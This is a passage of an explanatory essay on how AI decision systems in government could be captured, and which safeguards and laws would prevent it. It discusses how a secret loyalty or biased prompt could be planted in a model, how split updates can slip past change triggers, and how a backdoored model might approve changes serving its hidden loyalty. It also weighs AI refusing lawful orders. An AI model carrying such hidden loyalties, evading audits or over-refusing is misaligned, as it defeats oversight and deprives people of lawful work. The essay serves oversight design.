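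Economists noticed the problem because airlines that flew only within California or Texas did not need the board's permission, and their fares were far below those on interstate routes of similar length. Senate hearings publicised the comparison in 1975, Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Passengers could see their own fares throughout that time, but most had no way of knowing what they would have paid under another system.

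The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the Carpenter and Moss definition "exceptionally demanding", mainly because people disagree about what the public interest is. Defining capture by ends that the law did not set avoids some of that disagreement, since it is easier to establish what a statute says than what the public interest is, but it does not make intent easier to prove.

### Stalin's power over appointments

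On 3 April 1922 the Central Committee of the Russian Communist Party, which ran the Soviet state, confirmed Joseph Stalin as its general secretary, an appointment the newspaper *Pravda* announced in a brief notice. Stalin now led the Secretariat, which kept the party's personnel records and assigned officials to jobs. Siegelbaum's *Lenin's Succession* describes it as "not a particularly exalted institution" at the time. *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, follows the usual account, in which control of appointments, information and discipline soon turned this managerial post into a base for winning power.

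Lewin (2003), in *Rebuilding the Soviet nomenklatura 1945-1948*, reports that the party's assignment office placed 10,351 officials during 1922 and 12,227 between May and December 1923. By the middle of 1926, the party had lists of 1,535 important state and party posts that nobody could fill without approval from the Central Committee's offices. The party's rules still said that local members elected their secretaries, but in practice the members elected the candidate that the party leadership in Moscow chose.

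Historians call the next step a "circular flow of power". In Harris's summary (*Stalin as General Secretary*, 2009), Stalin chose provincial secretaries and gave them job security, and in return they voted for him at party congresses. The congress elected the Central Committee, which chose the general secretary. On this account, Stalin used the votes to remove his rivals one after another.

At the party congress of April 1923, Stalin called for officials who would accept the party's directives "as their very own", and said it was essential to study every nominee in detail.

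In *The Bolshevik Party Transformed* (2017), the historian James Harris argues from the Soviet archives that the Secretariat could not have chosen officials for their loyalty to Stalin. The party grew from about 20,000 members in February 1917 to more than 500,000 by the mid-1920s, most of them with little education. The Secretariat had to find administrators among them for a fast-growing network of local organisations. According to its own records, it assigned people "completely blindly", and Harris found very little evidence that Stalin used it to appoint people for their personal loyalty.

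The appointment figures support Harris. Placing 12,227 people in eight months means about 50 a day, weekends included, which would be too many to study anybody in detail. Lewin describes officials crowding the corridors as they waited for their papers, and party members who compared the office to a labour exchange and a transit depot. At a meeting in December 1926, one speaker complained that almost the whole pool of activists had been moved around in two years. If provincial secretaries moved as often as the activists did, Stalin was not giving them the secure jobs that the circular flow requires.

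Harris argues that the secretaries had good reasons of their own to side with Stalin and the rest of the leadership, whoever had appointed them. Provincial organisations were short of people who could run an office, and feuds between local leaders often brought their work to a standstill. The centre usually dealt with a feud by transferring the people involved. In late 1923 Leon Trotsky, Stalin's main rival, demanded that members elect all party committees and that the centre stop assigning officials. His plan would have ended the transfers and let a barely educated membership choose the leaders.

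The archival evidence is not conclusive. An official who picks somebody for loyalty need not record the reason, and an overloaded office could have placed thousands of clerks and factory managers without scrutiny while carefully choosing the few dozen provincial secretaries whose votes counted. But those who hold the usual view often reason from the result, as Stigler did. They infer that because Stalin won, the appointments must have been the means. Harris concludes, without excusing Stalin, that local officials' weak commitment to open debate gave him the chance to put off democratic reform indefinitely.

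A few insiders saw the danger early. In notes dictated from his sickbed, Vladimir Lenin warned that Stalin had gathered enormous power as general secretary. On 4 January 1923 he proposed replacing Stalin with someone "more tolerant, more loyal, more polite and more considerate to the comrades". Party leaders discussed the notes after Lenin's death in 1924 but kept Stalin in the post, partly because they feared Trotsky more. Two senior economic managers later disputed how many posts the lists should cover. Hardly anyone outside the leadership could object. *Revolution and Politics in Russia* quotes Nikita Khrushchev telling the party congress of 1956 that 99% of those present had known very little about Stalin before 1924.

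Local party secretaries gained at first from the system of Central Committee appointments, but in the 1930s Stalin had huge numbers of officials shot or imprisoned, including many who owed their careers to that system. By 1946, more than 41,000 posts depended on the Central Committee. Stalin kept control until he died in 1953.

### Who handled the emperor's papers

A ruler who appoints every official can still depend on the people who decide what he reads. Niu takes three cases from Chinese history as templates for what AI could do to a government: a chancellor who punished truthful reports, eunuchs who controlled the flow of documents, and secretaries who drafted the emperor's replies. All three cases are well documented, and the record only partly fits the templates.

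Zhao Gao was chancellor to the second emperor of the Qin dynasty. In 207 BC, according to the historian Sima Qian, he brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him what it was. Some said nothing, some agreed that it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said "deer" prosecuted on other pretexts, and from then on everyone feared him. Niu reads this as a test of which officials would put obedience above the facts.

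Sima Qian wrote about a century later, under the dynasty that replaced the Qin and had reasons to make it look bad. His book gives a second version of the story in a biography of another minister, where everybody says "horse" and the emperor is so alarmed that he sends for a diviner to find out whether he is losing his mind. In an older text by Lu Jia, usually dated to the 190s BC, Zhao Gao drives a carriage pulled by the deer, and the officials split evenly. The tale evidently began circulating soon after the events, but the details that matter most to Niu's argument, who lied and what happened to those who didn't, change from one version to the next.

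Sima Qian also blames the emperor. Two years before the deer episode, an envoy returned from the east and reported a rebellion, and the emperor handed him over for punishment. The next envoy said that there were only some bandits and that the local authorities had caught them, and the emperor was pleased. So the emperor was already punishing accurate reports, whatever his chancellor did. Shortly after the deer episode, Zhao Gao forced the emperor to kill himself. The next ruler had Zhao Gao killed within weeks, and the dynasty fell soon afterwards.

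The second case comes from the Tang dynasty. After a huge rebellion that began in 755, emperors wanted a faster way to send orders than the regular ministries, so they gave the work to palace eunuchs. The eunuchs who carried documents between the emperor and his ministers became commissioners with their own offices. Niu argues that they gained power by deciding which papers the emperor saw first. In a hypothetical example, a report of famine reaches the emperor after he has approved a military campaign, too late to affect the decision. Niu does not cite any document that the eunuchs are known to have delayed.

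Historians give at least as much weight to soldiers. In his chapter on the late Tang court in *The Cambridge History of China* (1979), Michael Dalby describes how eunuchs came to command the palace army, which let them choose and remove emperors. In 835 the emperor Wenzong backed a plot to kill the leading eunuchs, but it failed, and their troops killed his chief ministers and more than a thousand other people. Wenzong knew who controlled his court but lacked the force to do anything about it. A warlord massacred the eunuchs in 903 and overthrew the dynasty four years later.

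Niu also quotes the historian Ouyang Xiu on how the commissioners' power overtook the chancellor's. Ouyang's best-known remarks on this are about the decades after the Tang fell, when ordinary officials had taken over the commissioners' post. Handling documents could therefore give people who were not eunuchs great power, but the Tang case alone does not show how much of the eunuchs' power came from the documents and how much from the army.

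The third case is the closest to modern software. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 because he wanted to decide everything himself. His successors could not keep up with the paperwork and relied on grand secretaries, who attached a slip with a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could accept the proposal or write something else in red ink. Niu concludes that the secretaries' drafts in effect became the decisions because accepting them was so much easier.

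But emperors often had eunuchs from a second office, the Directorate of Ceremonial, write the red-ink replies for them, and these eunuchs could change or ignore what the secretaries proposed. A secretary who wanted to govern through his drafts needed an ally in the directorate. Zhang Juzheng, the most powerful of the secretaries, ran the government from 1572 to 1582, while the Wanli emperor was young, with the help of the directorate's head, Feng Bao. Much of what Zhang did, such as a new survey of the country's farmland, strengthened the state's finances, so he is not a clear example of an official serving private ends. After his death, Wanli dismissed his allies and confiscated his family's property.

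Wanli then resisted his secretaries in a way that Niu's account does not allow for. Ray Huang's *1587, A Year of No Significance* (1981) describes how he stopped answering, leaving documents unread and posts unfilled for years. His officials could do nothing, because a draft had no force without the emperor's approval in red ink. An agency can instead set up its software to send a draft letter unless somebody stops it. Whoever writes the drafts then has an advantage over the grand secretaries, because the drafts take effect even if a superior ignores them.

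### Computers in American cities and Soviet ministries

When governments first adopted computers, some people expected the technicians who understood them to gain power. The fullest early test of this idea was *Computers and Politics* (1982), by James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling and Kenneth Kraemer, who studied 42 American cities in the 1970s. The cities used computers for tasks such as budgeting, keeping police records and preparing tax bills. The researchers interviewed and surveyed officials to find out who decided how the computers were used and whose influence grew as a result.

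The four researchers compared four predictions about who would gain power from computers: technical experts, top managers looking for efficiency, a wider range of groups as information spread, or whoever was already in charge. The last prediction fitted best. Computing tended to strengthen the mayor or city manager where that person dominated, and the departments where strong departments shared power. The technicians had some influence of their own, but they mostly served the people who controlled their budgets. The researchers called this pattern "reinforcement politics".

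The people in charge usually captured bureaucracies without a plot, by choosing to buy the computer systems and print the reports that were useful to them. New York's officials may have treated RAND's fire models in the same way. Kling had earlier described a city he called Riverville, where a computer system was supposed to help welfare agencies coordinate their work with clients. It did little for the caseworkers, but it helped the city look well managed to the federal officials who paid for its programmes.

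The people who grew stronger had often won an election or held their posts lawfully, so reinforcement is not the same as capture. The study also relied heavily on what officials said about influence, which is hard to measure. And the cities mostly ran their own computers with their own staff, so the finding may not hold for a company that supplies the same model to hundreds of governments and belongs to no city's ruling group. If it does hold, the person most likely to misuse an agency's software is someone who already has power there, and the technicians are more likely to help that person than to compete with them.

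Soviet officials who felt threatened by a planned computer network stopped it. From the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kiev, promoted a system called OGAS, which was meant to connect a centre in Moscow with up to 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 local sites, and carry the data planners needed to run the whole economy. Anyone who ran it would have known more about Soviet industry than any single ministry did.

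The ministries had good reason to dislike a network that would collect figures directly from the factories. Planners often based a factory's next target on its last results, so managers hid spare capacity and stocks to get targets they could meet. Ministries bargained with the planners in much the same way, and the network could have exposed both the managers and the ministries.

In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), Benjamin Peters describes the Politburo meeting of 1 October 1970 at which the full plan failed. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, proposed a more modest plan. He is said to have praised computers he had seen on a poultry farm near Minsk, where they controlled the lights and music to make the hens lay more eggs. His ministry was also competing with the Central Statistical Administration for control of the network. The American armed services had similarly competed to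 write the nuclear war plan SIOP-62, but the Air Force won and that plan went ahead.

The Soviet leadership let ministries and factories build their own computer systems, many of which could not exchange data. Each ministry kept control of its information until the Soviet Union collapsed. Bureaucratic rivalry was not the only obstacle to Glushkov's network, which would have been enormously expensive, and some economists preferred to give factories better incentives. The ministries' resistance also did harm, because they were protecting their ability to mislead the planners.

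OGAS is the only one of these precedents in which the people who stood to lose acted before the system existed. They were powerful, understood what the network would do, and could each see how it threatened them. Benefit claimants rarely have any of these advantages when an agency buys software.

### What carries over to software

The table compares these bureaucracies with automated systems on six points.

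| Feature | Earlier bureaucracies | Automated systems | Capture looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accomplices | Many people had to help, or at least obey | A few people with the right access may be enough | Easier |
| Speed | Influence usually built up over years | One edit can take effect the same day | Easier, though a sudden shift is more visible |
| Uniformity | Officials carried out the same order differently | The same instruction reaches every case | Easier to direct, but also easier to detect and overturn |
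| Ease of copying | Each new office needed its own trusted person | A copied model or prompt takes its bias along | Easier where agencies share software |
| Logs | Reasons often went unwritten, and archives stayed shut | Software can record each change and each output | Harder, if someone outside the scheme holds the logs |
| Reversibility | Appointees fought to keep their posts | Staff can restore old settings quickly | Harder to sustain, unless the agency has lost the staff to run anything else |

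The number of accomplices probably makes the biggest difference. Suppose each person who knows about a scheme independently has a 1% chance of exposing it in any year. If 1,000 people know, the chance that it stays secret for a year is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. If three people know, the chance is 97% for one year and 74% for ten years.

However, secrecy mattered less in most of the older cases. Officials at the Qin court knew that Zhao Gao was calling a deer a horse, and Emperor Wenzong knew that eunuchs commanded his palace army. These captors relied on fear or shared interests, so exposure alone would not have stopped them. A contractor who secretly biases a grants model can rely on neither, and may lose everything once somebody finds the instruction.

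The gap in speed is widest when software takes the place of a formal rule. Caputo describes a recent revision of the American limit on fine-particle air pollution, in which changing one number took three years and some 700,000 public comments. A programme manager can change a threshold in a benefits system in a morning. Slow procedures are a burden, and Caputo thinks they have made government less effective, but nobody could have changed the pollution limit without the affected industries hearing about it.

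Stalin's Secretariat sent out thousands of people it barely knew, and they spent much of their time quarrelling with each other. Instructing a model avoids such feuds, and the instruction is not misunderstood in one province but followed correctly in another. This consistency helps whoever controls the model, but it would also help an investigator, who could find one instruction behind thousands of decisions instead of having to establish what thousands of officials had in mind.

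A biased prompt spreads easily only among agencies that use compatible software and trust the same supplier. The Soviet ministries' separate systems were wasteful, but anyone who wanted to control them all would have had to take them over one at a time. Many governments today are accidentally protected in a similar way, because their old systems can barely exchange data. Every project that connects those systems removes some of this protection.

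Good logs would improve on the older record. Harris could test the usual account of the Secretariat only because the archives opened after 1991, nearly seventy years after Stalin took charge of it. A log held by someone outside the scheme could show within days who changed an instruction and which cases the change affected. Caputo adds that AI could let courts and legislators examine very large records at much lower cost.

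The people who captured earlier bureaucracies also gained allies through the offices they controlled. Provincial secretaries had votes at the party congress, and the Tang eunuchs had troops. Someone who biased a model that ranks grant applications would gain no such allies from the software, and a minister could decide to switch it off. To survive discovery, they would need other support, perhaps from the firms the model had favoured or a political leader who liked the results. They might also be protected if the agency had no other way to process applications.

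## What would prevent or reveal capture

To capture a decision system, someone has to get the power to change it, make the change, keep outsiders from noticing, and keep the results in place if they do notice. Each safeguard in the table makes one or two of these steps harder and has little effect on the others.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | Main cost | Likely way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
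| Different people set policy, run the system and evaluate it | Changing the system alone | Slower repairs, more staff | One superior can dismiss them all |
| Logged and published changes | Hiding or denying a change | Fraudsters can read them too | The suspects keep the log |
| Outside access to data | Hiding a bias in the results | Risks to privacy | The agency withholds the data that matter |
| Competing models and suppliers | Steering many agencies through one company | More contracts and testing | The rivals share the same faults |
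| Appeals that can change the system | Keeping the results in place | Delays, some mistaken reversals | Each ruling helps only one person |
| Staff who can do the work by hand | Making the system impossible to switch off | Salaries | The next budget cut removes them |

### Dividing control and recording changes

In the hypothetical ministry that pays grants to small firms, three people could be enough to change the prompt. Under a stricter arrangement, a policy office would write the criteria, an IT office would put them into the system, and an evaluation office would test each change before it took effect. A manager who wanted to favour a friend's company would then need help in all three offices. Forethought recommends a similar division inside AI companies, with different human teams in charge of different stages of development, even once AI can do the work.

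Peterson would also restrict who sees the evaluators' feedback, because officials who learn exactly why a draft failed can keep revising it until it passes. But honest officials also need to know what was wrong. Perhaps evaluators could give their full reasons to an outside auditor and a shorter version to the officials.

These divisions achieve little if one person can dismiss everybody involved. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside American agencies. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is safer because it belongs to Congress, but it depends on agencies to give it access.

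A log is most useful when somebody outside the agency holds a copy. Forethought suggests a digital fingerprint for the model itself, a short code calculated from all the model's numbers that changes if any of them changes. If several bodies store the fingerprint and regularly check the model against it, they can tell whether anyone has altered the model. This check can't detect a secret loyalty that somebody planted before the first fingerprint was taken.

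American records law only partly protects the records that could reveal capture. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reported new guidance in August. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, prompts are probably federal records if an agency saves them in its own systems and uses them for official business. An agency has not necessarily "received" a chat that stays on a supplier's website. Some products let users switch logging on or off, and a log that an employee keeps only for convenience is probably a personal file.

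Under the guidance, relying on AI material in a decision is a reason to keep that material, so the guidance would probably cover prompts like the ones behind the humanities grant terminations. But in practice, the person who typed a chat may be the first to judge whether it should be kept.

### Data, rival models and people to fall back on

An auditor may gain more from the right to run pairs of nearly identical invented applications through a system than from a large release of data, and these tests expose nobody's file. Agencies have little guidance on such audits. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that GAO found OMB had not clearly explained how to evaluate and audit AI systems that process sensitive information.

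A second model from another company could check a sample of the first model's decisions, and officers could investigate any disagreements. American policy now favours using several suppliers, at least for defence and intelligence. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, orders the rapid adoption of advanced models "from multiple vendors", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* quotes the memorandum as saying that earlier policy had created "dangerous single-vendor dependencies".

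The same memorandum weakens another safeguard, AI companies' ability to limit how the government uses their technology. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly impose such limits, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Having several suppliers makes one company's hidden bias easier to spot, but it doesn't protect a supplier's ability to refuse certain uses if the government drops every supplier that does. Because a government can change suppliers, contract terms may not last as Forethought had hoped, even though a government can't alter them alone.

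Public services may also become more centralised. An order of 29 September 2026 creates America.gov, a portal that will let people ask about federal services in plain language and, where possible, complete transactions. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) notes that agencies will keep control of their own records and systems. But one system could still influence what people learn about many programmes, and so which ones they apply for.

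Appeals protect other people only if officials change the software to follow the ruling, which never happened after Terry Carney's rulings on Robodebt. A tribunal that had to publish its rulings, and could suspend a software setting for everyone, might have stopped the scheme two years earlier. But Caputo warns that cancelling every decision a flawed system has made could leave millions of people waiting, including many the flaw never affected. Caputo argues that courts should often send the matter back for correction or limit the remedy to the faulty part, and reserve cancellation for cases such as the systematic refusal of eligible claimants.

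An agency can keep some trained staff for a fraction of what it would cost to decide every case by hand. Suppose it decides 100,000 cases a year and each takes an officer half an hour. Deciding them all by hand would take about 31 officers working 1,600 hours each. Three officers could decide 9,600 randomly chosen cases, and auditors could compare the results with the software's. If the system had to be switched off, three people couldn't run the whole service, but they could handle urgent cases and train others. An agency can also decide not to automate a task. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many American state leaders skip the question of whether to use AI and go straight to how to use it.

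Nobody can yet measure how much these safeguards reduce the capture of AI systems, because there is no confirmed case to study. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary corruption. The economist Benjamin Olken found in 2007 that raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending on Indonesian village roads by about eight percentage points. The added audits also led the projects to employ more relatives of the people in charge, which auditors were less likely to punish.

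### Caputo's three proposals

An American court normally reviews an agency's decision on the administrative record, which is the documents and reasons the agency relied on. When a language model contributes to the decision, part of the explanation is in numbers that nobody can interpret. Caputo proposes three changes to administrative law to deal with this.

A "Model and System Dossier" would become part of the record whenever an agency relied on an AI system to make rules or decide cases. It would describe what the system does, where its data came from, how it performed for different groups, how testers tried to make it fail, and how the agency monitors it. It would contain a log of changes, the names of the officials responsible, and the limits in the supplier's contract. It would also record whether human reviewers ever use their discretion. Dossiers for higher-stakes systems would need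 more detail.

Because the dossier would have legal force, people could sue over what it left out. Charlotta Kronblad never got the code behind Gothenburg's school placements, but a dossier should have told her how the code measured distances. If a supplier claimed that details were trade secrets, Caputo would let the court and the challenger's experts see them in confidence.

The dossier would be less effective against someone who never admits to using AI. In the humanities grants case, a duty to file one would have made it unlawful to leave ChatGPT out of the record, but the plaintiffs would still have had to discover its use.

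The second proposal, a "material-model-change trigger", would apply when an update significantly changed outcomes, the factors behind them, the treatment of particular groups or the model's basic design. The agency would have to update the dossier, give public notice and explain the expected effect. If the update changed the standard the agency applied, the agency would in effect have amended its rule and would have to follow the usual amendment procedure. Caputo expects the objection that the Supreme Court, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, barred judges from requiring public comment when an agency changes its interpretation of its rules. Caputo answers that the trigger depends on the substance of the change.

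Someone could evade the trigger by splitting a large change into smaller ones. Suppose the ministry treats a change of three percentage points in any region's approval rate as material. Two updates that each cut the southern rate by two points would go unannounced, although together they cut it by four. To prevent this, the agency would have to compare each version with the last announced version, rather than the previous one. It could do so by running the same past applications through both.

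Under the third proposal, "deference to audit", courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if an independent body had verified that the agency met a defined audit standard. Courts would be more sceptical of agencies that skipped the audit. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general. Caputo would divide the auditing among units inside agencies, GAO and the inspectors general, and a central office that would audit the highest-impact systems.

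This presumption could protect a captured system. An audit for quality, fairness and accuracy might pass a model that slightly favoured the customers of one accounting company, because those customers are not a legally protected group and the model would still be right most of the time. Questioning a model seldom exposes a secret loyalty, so an audit that deserved deference would also have to examine the training data, who could change the system, and who gained from the changes.

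No court or legislature is known to have adopted the full scheme. OMB requires agencies to reassess a high-impact system after a significant modification, but they do so internally.

### Overseers who use the same models

Caputo argues more broadly that since the 1880s, harder problems have required more expert and more complicated agencies, which courts, legislators and citizens have struggled to understand. Lawmakers and judges have responded by demanding more procedure, which has made government slower and no easier to follow. AI could change this by making it easier to understand what an agency did.

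A congressional aide could ask which assumption drives a cost estimate and how the result changes without it. A disabled claimant could get a specific explanation of a refusal instead of a form letter, and the evidence needed to appeal. AI auditors could check every decision, even where people can check only a sample. A court that orders a correction to an algorithm improves every later case, while correcting one biased official helps the people that official deals with.

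Caputo says the proposal fails unless oversight becomes cheaper relative to the complexity of what it oversees. Suppose an audit costs $2 million for a system that makes a million decisions a year, or $2 a decision. If a system ten times as large and complex cost $5 million to audit, the cost would fall to 50 cents a decision. If it cost $20 million, the cost would still be $2 a decision, and the dossier would only add paperwork. Caputo expects the relative cost to fall because checking work usually costs less than producing it and an audit can be reused across cases. That may be true of audits for accuracy, but it is less likely to be true of audits for hidden loyalties, which are hard to find even in small models.

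Overseers who use the same model as the agency, or a similar one, may miss the same problems. Suppose an agency's own checks miss 20% of biased changes. If a congressional office's checks independently miss 20%, only 4% get past both. If the office misses 60% of the changes that the agency missed, because their models are alike, 12% get past both. A model with a secret loyalty would be worse still, since it might recognise changes that serve the same loyalty and approve them.

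Buying from a different company helps only somewhat, because models from rival companies make many of the same mistakes. Caputo warns that suppliers could gain leverage over agencies, and recommends audit rights, contracts that make it easy to switch suppliers, in-house expertise and publicly built AI for core functions. Overseers could also plant known faults in test files and count how many their tools find. Some checks don't need a language model. For example, anyone with the published weights and data could recalculate a region's share of a fund in a spreadsheet.

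Caputo suggests that GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office could build and maintain the tools for Congress. Such tools can read only what an agency hands over, and Caputo concedes that they can't help legislators who don't want to conduct oversight. O'Keefe and colleagues propose research on whether government AI could itself send committees regular updates, comply automatically with subpoenas, or submit to another AI's audit without revealing secrets.

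Courts have to worry about accuracy as well as access. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew or replaced error-filled rulings after their staff had used AI to help draft them. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how an injunction can work when software acts faster than a judge. A waiting period might help more than a better research tool. If an agency had to give 14 days' notice before cancelling 50,000 permits, the holders could go to court before the cancellations took effect.

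### Software that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces officials who might have refused an unlawful order, developers could train the AI to refuse such orders too. Cullen O'Keefe, Christoph Winter and two co-authors develop this idea in a 2025 article, *Law-Following AI*. They contrast law-following systems with "AI henchmen", which obey their principals even when that means breaking the law. Forethought also wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help others break it.

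Somebody then has to decide what the law is. In practice, developers now decide, because they train the models. That gives private companies a say over government policy. It is also risky for the companies, because the federal appeals court's reasoning against Anthropic could apply to a model trained to refuse unlawful orders.

The executive could instead decide what is lawful through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions agencies treat as binding. But the president appoints its head, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the office needs reform to stop it from issuing biased opinions that permit harmful uses of AI. Under NSPM-11, according to NTD, commanders and agency heads are responsible for ensuring that AI is used lawfully. A model that followed their judgement would offer little protection against them. Judges have the most authority and independence, but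 they usually rule after the event.

A model that followed the government's official position would have sent out the Robodebt notices. A model that refused whenever a government lawyer had doubts would have stopped the scheme, but it would also have blocked many policies that courts would later have upheld.

Even an automated system that is good at judging legality would refuse many lawful orders, because most orders are lawful. Suppose an agency gives its system 10,000 orders a year, of which ten are unlawful, and the system refuses 90% of the unlawful ones and 1% of the lawful ones. It would refuse nine unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones. The agency would need somebody to override the mistaken refusals, and that person could also override the correct ones.

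A narrower rule would be easier to apply. The system would refuse only actions that a court order or a plain statutory rule forbids, and would send doubtful cases to an official outside the chain of command. For example, software could apply the Arkansas rule on keeping home care during an appeal without having to interpret constitutional law.

Peterson models a form of misuse that relies on contested actions that pass review, and narrow refusals would not stop it. Forethought says that some dangerous acts, such as planting a secret loyalty, may not be illegal and would need a separate ban. It also warned in 2025 that determined users could get around models' safeguards. Claude has refused some government requests, but no public evidence shows that those requests were unlawful, so the refusals are not evidence that law-following AI works.

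### What the law requires in December 2026

The rules in the United States, the European Union and Canada differ most in which software they cover.

| | United States | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | OMB memo of April 2025 | Data protection law and the AI Act | Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
| Status for benefit decisions | Safeguards due since April 2026 for high-impact uses | Data protection law applies, main AI Act duties postponed | In force, with newer duties extended to older systems in June 2026 |
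| Software that only follows fixed rules | Not covered | Covered by data protection law | Covered |
| Review before launch | By someone else in the agency | Mostly by the supplier itself | By experts, above the lowest risk level |
| National security | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets seven minimum practices for high-impact uses. Agencies must test the system before launch, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the operators, provide human oversight, take feedback, and offer human review and appeals "when appropriate". None requires an outside audit or staff who could do the work by hand. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices, and small pilots are exempt.

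The memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't sue merely because an agency ignored it. It also excludes software that only follows human-written rules, so it probably wouldn't cover an American copy of Robodebt.

The memo does not apply to national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from its minimum practices. NSPM-11 governs those systems instead, and it replaced a Biden-era memorandum that put caution first, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). NSPM-11 places accountability in the chain of command, not with an outside regulator. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

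A second OMB memo, from December 2025, implements the president's order against "woke AI" by requiring the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that a vendor reselling another company's model may have to disclose the system prompts, filters and extra training it has added. These disclosures would help an agency discover a hidden instruction. But OMB also told agencies not to demand sensitive technical information, so they may not get the training data.

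The European Union's AI Act has banned a few practices since February 2025, including some kinds of social scoring. Its main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets public benefits, include logging, human oversight and registration in a public database. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Many systems that public authorities already use have until August 2030 to comply. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

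The EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, gives people some rights against decisions made entirely by software, though national laws can authorise such decisions if they provide safeguards. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An agency in the EU therefore can't escape the law just by having an official sign what the software recommends. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of such decisions, and that a court or regulator must weigh any claim that the explanation would reveal trade secrets. These rights belong to individuals, so the ministry's small firms would mostly lack them.

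Canada's directive on automated decision-making covers software that assists or replaces officials, including software that only follows fixed rules. Departments must publish an impact assessment before launching a system and tell people how to challenge a decision. At the two highest risk levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also keep the right to inspect and test a supplier's system.

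### How far agencies comply

American agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices or stop using the system. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had moved four others out of deployment, which exempted those four. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

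The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Some of these changes may have been correct, since two of Energy's entries were versions of Microsoft's Copilot office assistant. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation neither answered the reporters nor posted updated inventories. Even when an agency completes a field in its inventory, the entry doesn't show that the safeguard it describes would stop anyone from misusing the system.

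An August 2026 memo from the Office of Personnel Management shows how an agency can lawfully avoid the "high-impact" label. The memo says AI that helps evaluate job applicants will probably not count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that this applies only if an official independently reviews the applicant's documents and decides on that basis. If officials merely approve the AI's output, the use stays high-impact.

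The distinction is sensible, but an agency that wants to avoid the extra duties has a reason to overstate how thorough its reviews are. To expose false descriptions, Caputo suggests that auditors look for officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could read the files, and for officials who never override the software. The American inventory does not require agencies to report approval times or override rates.

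There is less evidence from the European Union and Canada. Nobody can measure compliance with the AI Act's postponed duties yet. Canadian departments have published a few dozen impact assessments, while the government's register lists more than 400 AI uses. Many of those uses make no decisions about anyone, so the gap doesn't show how many assessments are missing.
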